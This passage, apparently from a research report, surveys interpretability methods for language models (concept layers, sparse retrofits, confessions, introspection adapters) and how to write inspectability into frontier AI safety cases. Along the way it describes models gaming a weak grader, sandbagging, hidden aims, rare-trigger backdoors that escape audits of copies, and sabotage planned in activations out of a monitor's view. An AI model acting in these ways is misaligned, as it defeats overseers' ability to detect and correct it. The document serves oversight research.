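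A person can write down a few hundred features of birds, but general text needs far more concepts, and somebody has to label the training data with them. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs automated this:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and tagged each with its topic, purpose, tone and other details, producing about 500 million tags.
2. Software grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning, discarded the incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. The team added short fixed lists for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment, bringing the total to 33,732.
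3. A smaller model learned to assign these labels and applied them to the entire training corpus.

An AI system could give a convincing name to a group of passages that have nothing in common, so volunteers checked the labels. One group saw only the words that were unusually frequent in passages with a given label. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of cases, found 27% borderline and judged 17% incoherent. For 34 concepts, other volunteers rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but different concepts. The labels are therefore meaningful on the whole, but the sample was small, and an auditor couldn't assume that any particular label was good.

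### How the concept layer works

An ordinary transformer passes the output of its top layer, a list of numbers, to a final component that gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer sits between the top layer and this component. It divides the list into contributions from the 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 others that the model learns without labels, plus a residual containing whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts can be active for each token.

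The final component only multiplies and adds, so each token's logit splits up in the same way:

ℓ = Σφ + ρ

Here ℓ is the logit, each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the contribution of the residual. Suppose the model is about to write "basil" with a logit of 6.0. "Italian cooking" contributes 2.5, an unlabelled concept contributes 1.5, "gardening" contributes 0.5 and the residual contributes 1.5. Together, the three concepts contribute 4.5, or 75% of the logit. Removing only "Italian cooking" at this layer, with everything else unchanged, lowers the logit to exactly 3.5.

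The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so it would be exact even if the model ignored its concepts entirely. The useful information is how large the residual is and whether the concepts match their labels, both of which depend on training.

The labels apply to whole passages, so during training the model must learn which tokens express which concept. If it gives a concept probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens, the probability that the concept appears at least once is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training compares this probability with the passage's label. Other penalties train the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss without duplicating them. The software also switches off the residual at random to keep the model from depending on it too much.

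### Five conditions for an explanation

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions. A model can meet them for one kind of explanation and fail them for another.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts named in the explanation help to produce the output | The final component reads only the output of the concept layer |
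| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change, within a stated tolerance | The contributions add up to the logit |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the changes used to test the explanation | Training hides tokens at random and, later on, inserts concepts |
| Interpretation | The descriptions given to people are accurate | The model learns from labelled passages |
| Coverage | The named parts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the rest is reported | Training discourages a large residual |

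Agreement and coverage each include a number that a developer can choose before training, so they are easier to turn into requirements than a general promise of transparency.

Validity deals with the problem that missing words cause for LIME and SHAP. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that learns by filling in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is a familiar input. This only partly solves the problem, because the software also uses inputs that never occur in training. It scores the words in a prompt by adding up the model's sensitivity to blends of the hidden token and the real one.

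### What built-in interpretability costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Its share shrinks as models grow, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network gets larger. In a 10-million-parameter model, the same layer would make up about 89% of the total.

To find out whether the layer hurts performance more at larger scales, the team trained a range of smaller models with and without it. They concluded that it causes a small setback that stays fixed as models grow. They then used the small models to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget for the small models. They predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. Three of their four measures of interpretability were also close to the predictions, and the fourth was better than predicted.

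There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The smallest concept models were unusually weak because the concept layer took up most of their parameters. This handicap faded as the models grew, which made concept models seem to improve faster than ordinary ones and could hide a small but growing drop in performance. The test at 8 billion parameters also included only a concept model. Comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without concepts would measure the concepts' effect on performance much more directly.

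Instead, Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models from other developers, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. The table gives average scores on seven tests before the final training on instructions, and on a different set of six afterwards:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
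| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8, though they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, it scores 26% below their average of 45.4. The company's claim that the model is within about 10% of its peers applies only to the version before instruction training.

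The concept layer does not explain the whole gap. The other models had more compute, and Guide Labs made some ordinary mistakes. It included little mathematics or code in the pretraining data, and late in the run it hid so many tokens that general-knowledge scores fell. Training on another 150 billion tokens with a better data mixture raised the average score by 10 percentage points.

The team's decision to keep the residual is a better sign that interpretability reduces performance. Removing it would have automatically raised coverage to 100%, but when they tried this, performance dropped so much that they put it back. How much a concept layer reduces performance therefore depends on how much of the model's output it has to explain, and a figure of 4% extra parameters doesn't measure that.

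Even so, this adds far less compute than weight sparsity does. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, an ordinary amount for a model of its size. The two approaches differ in compute because Gao and colleagues wanted to understand every step of a computation, while Guide Labs wanted to understand only the last one.

### What the concept layer can miss

Concept leakage occurs when a concept carries information that isn't in its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A model with this concept might activate "sports" more strongly in text about men, and the concept might make the word "he" more likely as well as "goal". The reported contribution of "sports" would be numerically correct, and removing the concept would have exactly the predicted effect. An auditor checking for bias would still be misled, because the word "gender"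 would appear nowhere in the explanation.

The team tried to prevent this by often feeding the correct labels into the layer in place of the model's own predictions, so that less hidden information could pass through them. But correct labels aren't available when the model is in use, and the team phased out this protection in the later stages of training, when leakage could have developed. Their four measures of interpretability don't test for leakage directly.

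The company's coverage figures, 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after it, need the same caution because they include the unlabelled concepts. In the "basil" example, the labelled concepts account for only 3.0 of the 6.0, so a person can read 50% rather than 75%. The measure also ignores signs. If the labelled concepts add 4, the unlabelled ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, coverage is 7/8, or 87.5%, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Anthropic's warning about softmax linear units applies here, because the readable part can score highly while important information is somewhere else.

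The transformer beneath the concept layer is as opaque as any other, and the company doesn't claim to explain it. An auditor can see that the concept "Italian cooking" made "basil" more likely, but not why the model brought up Italian cooking. If a hidden aim led a model to steer a conversation towards some subject, the concept layer could describe that subject accurately and reveal nothing about the aim.

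The choice of concepts makes this limitation worse. Science accounts for 38% of them, because the list reflects what the training documents are about, and only 8 of the 33,732 labels concern alignment. The model might therefore help show whether a medical answer drew on the right topics, but few of its concepts cover deception or the suspicion that it is being tested. A developer could include such concepts if someone could label enough examples before training. Probes also need labelled examples, but an auditor can train a new probe after the model is finished.

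Later training can also undo some of the design. During instruction training, Guide Labs kept the penalties meant to preserve interpretability, and coverage rose slightly. But the measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, which should be low, rose from 1.55 to 2.86, and the team isn't sure why. Guide Labs also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows how the concept layer would be affected by reinforcement learning, which can make a chain of thought less informative. No one has shown that either a concept layer or weight sparsity works in a frontier model.

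### How early the decision has to come

Madsen and colleagues believe that constraints work best during pretraining, while the model is forming its internal representations, and that adding them in fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees. Their scaling experiments don't test this, because every concept model in them had its concept layer from the start.

Steering in Steerling-8B gives some evidence on both sides. A person should be able to steer the model by strengthening a concept, and the team expected this to work once pretraining was over. For about a third of the concepts they tried, the layer didn't respond at any strength. For the rest, the model often wrote about the right subject but less fluently. Training had never included artificially strengthened concepts, so the model had not learned what to do with them. Rudin's side would predict this result, since a readable part that training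 never exercised turned out to be unreliable.

But the team didn't have to start again. They added four short rounds of training in which they inserted concepts and rewarded the model for expressing them. In a smaller trial of the same method, steering improved and scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. The full model's combined score for relevance and fluency rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, about the same as the earlier version scored when someone described the concept in the prompt. The four rounds used about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the model's training up to that point, but they repaired a concept layer that the model already had.

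## Retrofitting a finished model, and how the options compare

Guide Labs could repair Steerling-8B's steering with little effort because the model already had a concept layer. Most language models have nothing similar, so a method that could add one afterwards would be strong evidence against the claim that inspectability has to come first. Some researchers leave the finished model alone and train a more readable copy to study, which is useful only if it works like the original. Others change the model itself and expect the developer to deploy the changed version, which mainly has to be good enough to use.

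### Bridges

Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse models of Python code, also tried to use such models to explain an ordinary dense one. They took a finished 4-layer dense model and trained a 4-layer sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and feed-forward block. Each bridge is a pair of small translators, one turning the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and the other doing the reverse.

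Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also uses mixed models, in which text passes through the first few blocks of one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Training pushes the predictions of these mixed models towards those of the dense model. With eight blocks, choosing the dense or sparse version of each gives 256 combinations, but Gao and colleagues trained only on those that cross over once.

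One channel in the sparse model records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers used a prompt with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, a similar change had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to write a colon instead of starting a new line.

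These tests are informative because Gao and colleagues measured the effect in the dense model itself. But the tests cover only two hand-picked channels in a tiny model, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Sparse models are also too expensive to match a frontier model on everything it does. The researchers suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, but they haven't tried it.

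### Sparse weight decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite a model's existing weights instead of training a second network. They approximate a weight matrix W by multiplying two matrices that contain many zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Suppose a unit reads two inputs with weights 2 and −1 and writes to one output with weight 0.4. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the unit's value is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and it adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the output. An auditor can freeze the unit at its average value and see how the model's answer changes.

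The method works well on one matrix at a time. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing a single matrix required only 2,048 tokens of sample text and changed the loss by less than 0.001, according to the team's *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*. But this is an easy test because the rest of the 27-billion-parameter model stayed the same.

Replacing every matrix is harder because small errors build up from layer to layer. Yan and colleagues did this only for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero weights reduced it to 3.44, which is like going from choosing among 49 equally likely tokens to choosing among 31.

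The team also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Its loss was 3.45, but it needed 2.9 billion training tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the retrofit. The retrofit's circuits did at least as well as the from-scratch model's on four test tasks. This is evidence against the moderate version of the claim, that retrofitting takes much more resources than early design. The retrofit's token count leaves out GPT-2's original pretraining, but a developer who wants a dense model has to do that anyway.

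It is less clear that the retrofitted model still works like GPT-2. The final training optimized it to predict text rather than to imitate GPT-2, and two models with similar losses can make different mistakes. Yan and colleagues also scored each circuit against the replacement model rather than the original. In one experiment, though, they used a unit to edit GPT-2's original weights. The edit made "down" more likely relative to "left" after "The opposite of up is", with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts.

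Parameter decomposition, a related method, uses training to split a network's weights into components with separate functions, but it needs vast amounts of compute for large models. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces the compute by explaining only how the network handles chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one catch-all component. This suits an auditor who already has a suspicion, but a fault nobody suspects would probably stay in the catch-all component.

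### Fine-tuning a model to be easier to inspect

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed how a finished model moves information between tokens. They added a switch to every possible attention link and trained the model to turn off as many links as it could without exceeding a set loss. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its links with a target loss of 2.29, compared with a loss of 2.25 before this training. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, or fewer than ten links per attention head in a 64-token text.

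The changed models were much easier to study. In a test where GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the researchers needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of the original's preference for the right answer, but only 9 in the sparse version. Tracing which features influenced an answer took minutes instead of hours.

The same result suggests that the sparse version does the task differently, so its circuit doesn't explain the original. This doesn't matter to developers who deploy the sparse version, but they would have to repeat any safety tests done on the original. Draye and colleagues also warn that sparse circuits aren't complete explanations. Their method leaves the feed-forward layers as dense as before.

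Developers can also add concept layers late, at least in small models. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted one into a finished six-layer model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The layer converts 384 activations into scores for 100 concepts taken from Wikipedia's categories, then converts the scores back into 384 activations. The researchers retrained only the layers after it, which took 5 to 8 hours on one GPU.

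On a task of sorting news articles by topic, accuracy rose slightly, from 91.6% to 91.8%, but the concept layer changed the model's answers on 4.4% of the articles. Accuracy alone doesn't show these changes. Across the tasks, the old and new models gave the same answer 93% to 99% of the time.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes concept layers for models that generate text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) adds them at several depths of a text classifier, without hand-labelled concepts.

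A smaller change is to fine-tune the model to handle missing words. LIME and SHAP remove words from the input, and an ordinary model has not been trained to interpret the gaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of the fine-tuning examples. They tested this on 16 classification datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa, an older language model.

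An auditor can then hide the words that an explanation ranks as most important. If the explanation is faithful, hiding those words should reduce the model's performance more than hiding random ones. The check runs on the model that the developer deploys, not on a copy that might behave differently. The developer has to plan for it before fine-tuning, but not before pretraining.

### When a copy and the original disagree

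An explanation of a copy supports claims about the original model only as far as the two agree, and researchers usually measure agreement on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested agreement on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to match brackets, then made simplified copies of the kind researchers use to understand a model.

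A simplified copy that kept only four dimensions of part of the attention calculation made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably. Another simplified copy did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A copy can make a model look less or more reliable than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between copies and originals when models trained on Java code were tested on other languages.

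Rare triggers are the worst case for an auditor. If a backdoor responds to one input in a million, a comparison of the copy with the original on 10,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. The copy might not have the backdoor, so an auditor could examine it perfectly and still miss the backdoor in the original.

Sparse weight decomposition could make this problem worse, because it fits common activations closely at the expense of unusual ones. Yan and colleagues also tried fitting the weights directly, without any sample text. At their higher sparsity setting, this version was closer to the original matrix, with a relative error of 36.6% rather than 41.5%, but it predicted ordinary text less well. Their experiments don't show which version is more likely to preserve a backdoor.

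Biderman and colleagues recommend testing whether an explanation predicts how a model behaves after a controlled change in its inputs, including where the model should fail. An auditor could use a copy to make these predictions and test them on the original. This would expose many wrong explanations, but it wouldn't lead the auditor to a behaviour that the copy lacks.

### Training a model to report on itself

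Developers can also train a model to describe its own behaviour. OpenAI has trained models to write a confession after they answer. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep that reward and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of specified lengths for a grader that was bad at counting. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The grader became worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became nearly 100% accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them.

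Confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought, so a developer might still be able to use them after switching to latent reasoning. But a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and never mention a problem nobody asked about. It is also less likely to confess when it is confused about what it did. After training, the model gave fewer full confessions on a sandbagging test, often admitting to wrong answers without saying why it gave them. On OpenAI's monitorability tests, many monitors did worse with a confession than with a chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases.

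Most of these results are about a model confessing to its own recent answers. Barak and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a model is as accurate about another model's transcripts. An auditor who wanted a newly trained model to explain what an earlier version did would need to know this.

Introspection adapters are small add-ons that make a model describe habits it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make all of them report those behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues found that an agent with the adapter identified the fault in 59% of runs on AuditBench, the set of models with planted faults, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines the model's internals. But AuditBench's developers had reported 58% for text completion,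 which requires no change to the model, so the adapter's advantage may be small.

Even a very small adapter worked fairly well, which suggests that it brings out information the model already has. But the adapter's reports aren't reliable enough to accept on their own. For the two sandbagging models from AISI's auditing game, 33% of its answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. If one model in ten were sandbagging, a single report of sandbagging would be right only about 19% of the time. On another model, which had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the aim behind them.

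In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that introspection adapters missed some of the seven planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and made about half as many false reports, but it needs the fine-tuning dataset as well as the model.

### Training a model to write more of its reasoning

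In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues tried to make a finished model reason more openly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop partway through its 28 layers when the next token was easy to predict. This was meant to leave less spare computation for hidden planning, so that more of the reasoning would have to appear in the text.

At the researchers' preferred setting, the model used 6.4% fewer layers on average, and an AI judge's rating of its coherence fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. A more aggressive setting cut layer use by 22.4%, but coherence fell to 1.1. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the written reasoning affects the answers or is filler. The model can also still use all 28 layers at any time, so the method doesn't reduce its maximum opaque serial depth.

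### Comparing the three routes

The table compares reading a model as it is, building it to be readable, and retrofitting it. The figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the three options.

| | Reading it as it is | Building it to be readable | Retrofitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Researchers can test an explanation by changing activations, but several explanations may fit | Steerling-8B's concept contributions add up exactly at the last layer; sparse circuits do worse on stricter tests | Concept layers matched 93–99% of the original's classifications; sparse attention nearly matched its average loss |
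| Share of behaviour covered | Usually one property or prompt at a time | 89% of Steerling-8B's output, including unlabelled concepts; 10–15% of weights in sparse models on the strictest test | All 48 main matrices in GPT-2 Small, though few units have a checked meaning; 16 of 52 behaviours in one self-report test |
| Cost | Very little for a probe; about 500 generated tokens per activation for a natural language autoencoder | 4% of parameters for a concept layer, plus an uncertain loss of performance; 100 to 1,000 times the compute for sparse weights | Hours on one GPU for a small concept layer; about 600 fine-tuned models for an introspection adapter |
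| Largest scale shown | Frontier models | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters for self-reports; 7 billion for sparse attention; 124 million for replacing all the main matrices |
| Audits with planted faults | On AuditBench, 44% with the best internal tool and up to 58% with text completion | None | 59% on AuditBench with an introspection adapter; none for bridges, sparse weights or concept layers |

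Reading a model as it is may also be easier than the table suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects, and finding them required no extra training.

Nobody has compared the three routes directly. To do so, a developer could train an ordinary model and a readable one on the same data, retrofit a copy of the ordinary one, and plant the same faults in all three. Auditors would then get equal time with each. Yan and colleagues came closest when they compared their retrofit with a sparse model trained from scratch, but they planted no faults.

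A smaller missing experiment would be to plant a rare backdoor in a dense model, make its weights or attention sparse, and check whether the backdoor is still there and whether it is easier to find. GPT-2 would be large enough for a first attempt. It is also unknown whether these retrofits would survive a later round of reinforcement learning.

### What developers can add late

After pretraining, developers can already add confessions and self-reports of behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and can make the absence of a word meaningful. They can also make attention sparser in models of up to 7 billion parameters and add concept layers to small models. So a model's original design doesn't determine everything an auditor can learn from it. These successes narrow the strong version of the claim, that some inspectability can't be recovered, but they don't refute it.

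No retrofit has yet made all the weights of a large model readable, shown that an explanation of a copy holds for the original on rare inputs, or recovered long hidden reasoning from a model that depends on it.

Some late additions also depend on earlier preparation. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter needs the fine-tuning data. Introspection adapters work best when the developer still has a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. In one test, an adapter trained on such a copy reported two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time, compared with 8% and 10% when the model used for training already had the behaviours.

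## Writing inspectability requirements into a safety case

Several of the additions to finished models worked only because someone had kept the right data or an old checkpoint. A developer therefore needs to write down in advance what auditors will need, and why. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and other dangerous industries do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

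### Claims, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are what has to be true for the system to be safe enough. The argument breaks the objectives into smaller claims and explains why those claims together establish them. Evidence supports each claim, and the scope is the version of the system, the users and the safeguards that the case covers. A reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

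Suppose a developer claims that a coding assistant can't sabotage the company's software unnoticed. The argument is that sabotage takes a long plan, that the model has to write long plans down, and that a monitor reading them catches 95% of sabotage plans. The evidence for the last step is a thousand test transcripts. If the model can plan in its activations, the second step is false, and the transcripts, though still genuine, no longer support the conclusion. This problem is much easier to see in a written argument than in a list of good test results.

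Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Only the first column of the table comes from Apollo's paper.

| Claim | Inspection evidence that would support it | When the developer has to arrange it |
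|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Reward code, the graders' inputs and sampled transcripts | Before reinforcement learning |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Signs in the reasoning or activations of whether the model recognised the tests | Before pretraining, if test material has to stay out of the data |
| The model never attempted subversion while staff were using it | Complete logs of internal use | Before staff first use it |
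| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | A limit on hidden computation, and monitorability scores | Before pretraining for the limit, later for the scores |

The third claim is only as reliable as the logs, and nobody can use logs to rule out an action by an unmonitored agent. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

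That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is the nearest thing to a published safety case for a current frontier model. Its section on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend) contains eight numbered claims. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four things support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. Alone, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

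Four moderate reasons to think a model is safe make one strong reason only if they are unlikely to all fail together. Suppose four checks would each miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴), but if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it recognises a test, they miss it 30% of the time. Training records help because their contents don't depend on how the finished model behaves when someone is watching.

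### Why engineers start the case during design

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a shift in regulation from checking whether designs followed prescribed rules to setting goals and requiring developers to argue that their designs met them. Regulators made this change because developers knew the technology best and written rules went out of date. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases later, after fatal accidents in the late 1980s.

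Developers in some industries write the first version of the safety case before they build anything and update it throughout the system's life. Before construction starts, an engineer who can't support a claim can still change the design. Once the system exists, the engineer has to choose between an expensive rebuild and a weaker argument.

In *Interpretability requirements*, part of the University of York's guidance on machine learning, Ward asks what people need explained, when and to whom. One project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons, which requires explanations of single decisions. Another may be unable to tolerate any accident, so its developers need to understand the whole model well enough to predict what it will do. Ward says interpretability should influence the choice of model, which is made before training.

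The guidance was written for smaller models than today's. Nobody can yet explain the whole logic of a large language model, so requiring such an explanation would rule out all of them. But the guidance's questions are still useful, because developers can't know which records and tools to prepare until they decide whether the aim is to investigate incidents or to predict them.

Habli and colleagues add a method for connecting such requirements to the rest of a safety case. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four linked parts, covering ethics, the wider system around the model, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. One example is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors don't want it to recommend unnecessary vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers turn that requirement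 into a penalty during reinforcement learning. The claim about patients therefore determines part of the reward, so someone has to make it before training starts.

The same reasoning applies to inspection. If the safety case says that staff will stop a harmful plan in time, a monitor has to be able to read the plan. That requirement limits hidden computation and restricts what graders may read.

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them mostly because they seem sensible, and that critics have pointed to the lack of robust evidence. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but a comparison of accident rates would be stronger evidence. The argument for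 starting early therefore rests mainly on cost and on what nobody can recover later.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

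OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, introduced safety cases and reviews at each stage, including one before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release. Under the accompanying rules, models are trained without internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

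Documentation due before reinforcement learning can cover rewards and records, and reviews before staff use or release can cover tests. A limit on the model's depth needs a review before pretraining, because the architecture already exists by the later stages.

In October, three outside reviewers from the evaluation group METR examined the claim in Anthropic's report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk probably was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples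 that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Even so, the reviewers' reason for agreeing matters, because an argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. Inspection evidence would have to replace part of that argument, and some of the evidence for a model released next year depends on decisions its developer is making now.

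A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold is of little use if two informed parties can disagree about whether the same models have reached it.

Both companies have started to give outsiders more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR would be able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors and includes procedures for disputes,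 conflicts of interest and publication.

Even when an outside assessor has access to the evidence, the public may not be able to follow its reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Agreeing before training on a measure to publish would reduce this problem, because the developer could choose one that reveals little to competitors.

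### A form for a requirement

A requirement that an outsider can check needs about eight entries. The right-hand column fills them in for an invented monitorability floor.

| Entry | What it states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What has to be true of the model | A monitor can tell from the model's reasoning when it cheats or sabotages |
| Reason | The claim in the safety case that depends on it | "Staff would notice sabotage during internal use" |
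| Measure | How anyone would quantify it | True positive rate × true negative rate |
| Threshold | The result that counts as a pass | At least 0.60, after allowing for sampling error |
| Test conditions | What the testers and the monitor can see and do | Chain of thought only, medium effort, 200 attempts with misbehaviour and 200 without, on tests that were never in the training data |
| Who checks | Someone with no stake in a pass | An outside assessor |
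| Stage | When the check takes place | At the start of reinforcement learning, monthly during it, and before staff use |
| On failure | What the developer has to do | Stop, return to the last checkpoint that passed, and retest before any staff use |

The reason is easy to leave out, but it is the entry people will need most when circumstances change. If the company later finds a way to block every harmful action without reading the chain of thought, the reason shows that this floor no longer serves a purpose. If the model fails the test, the reason shows which claim the company has to withdraw.

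### What developers can check, and when

A developer can check some requirements before training. It can calculate NLS depth, the measure of hidden computation, from the planned design. It can also check whether the model's memory will be text or vectors, whether a written rule about graders exists, and whether the record-keeping software works in a trial run.

Other facts appear only during training. Engineers can check whether chains of thought are leaking to graders, measure monitorability at successive checkpoints and confirm that no records are missing. A developer that leaves these checks until the end may find a fault without learning when it started, after paying for all the training that followed it.

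Nobody can measure a few properties until the model is finished, including the success of an audit with planted faults, how much the model can do without writing anything, and its final monitorability. The developer can still set thresholds for these properties before training. The weak version of the claim about early requirements calls for only this, though there is no physical reason to set these thresholds before the test.

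Inspectability requirements should be fixed early because a failed test is expensive after a company has spent months and many millions of dollars on a model, and staff will then feel pressure to find the test unreasonable. Small trial models can give some warning before the main run, but they can't replace the final test because they can mislead, and GPT-6 Astra's performance without written reasoning exceeded forecasts by years.

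### An invented example

The following example is invented, including the thresholds. A company plans to build Heron, a model that will write code for the company's engineers. Heron runs its 40 layers twice for each token and has the same width and context length as the 60-layer model used earlier to explain NLS depth. Before pretraining, the company adopts five requirements.

| Requirement | Threshold | Checked | On failure |
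|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | NLS depth of at most 10,000 at the highest useful number of loops | Before pretraining and again afterwards | Change the design, or ask for an exception |
| Rule on graders | No grader or data filter reads the chain of thought; 3,000 random episodes a week with no leak | During reinforcement learning | Return to a checkpoint from before the leak |
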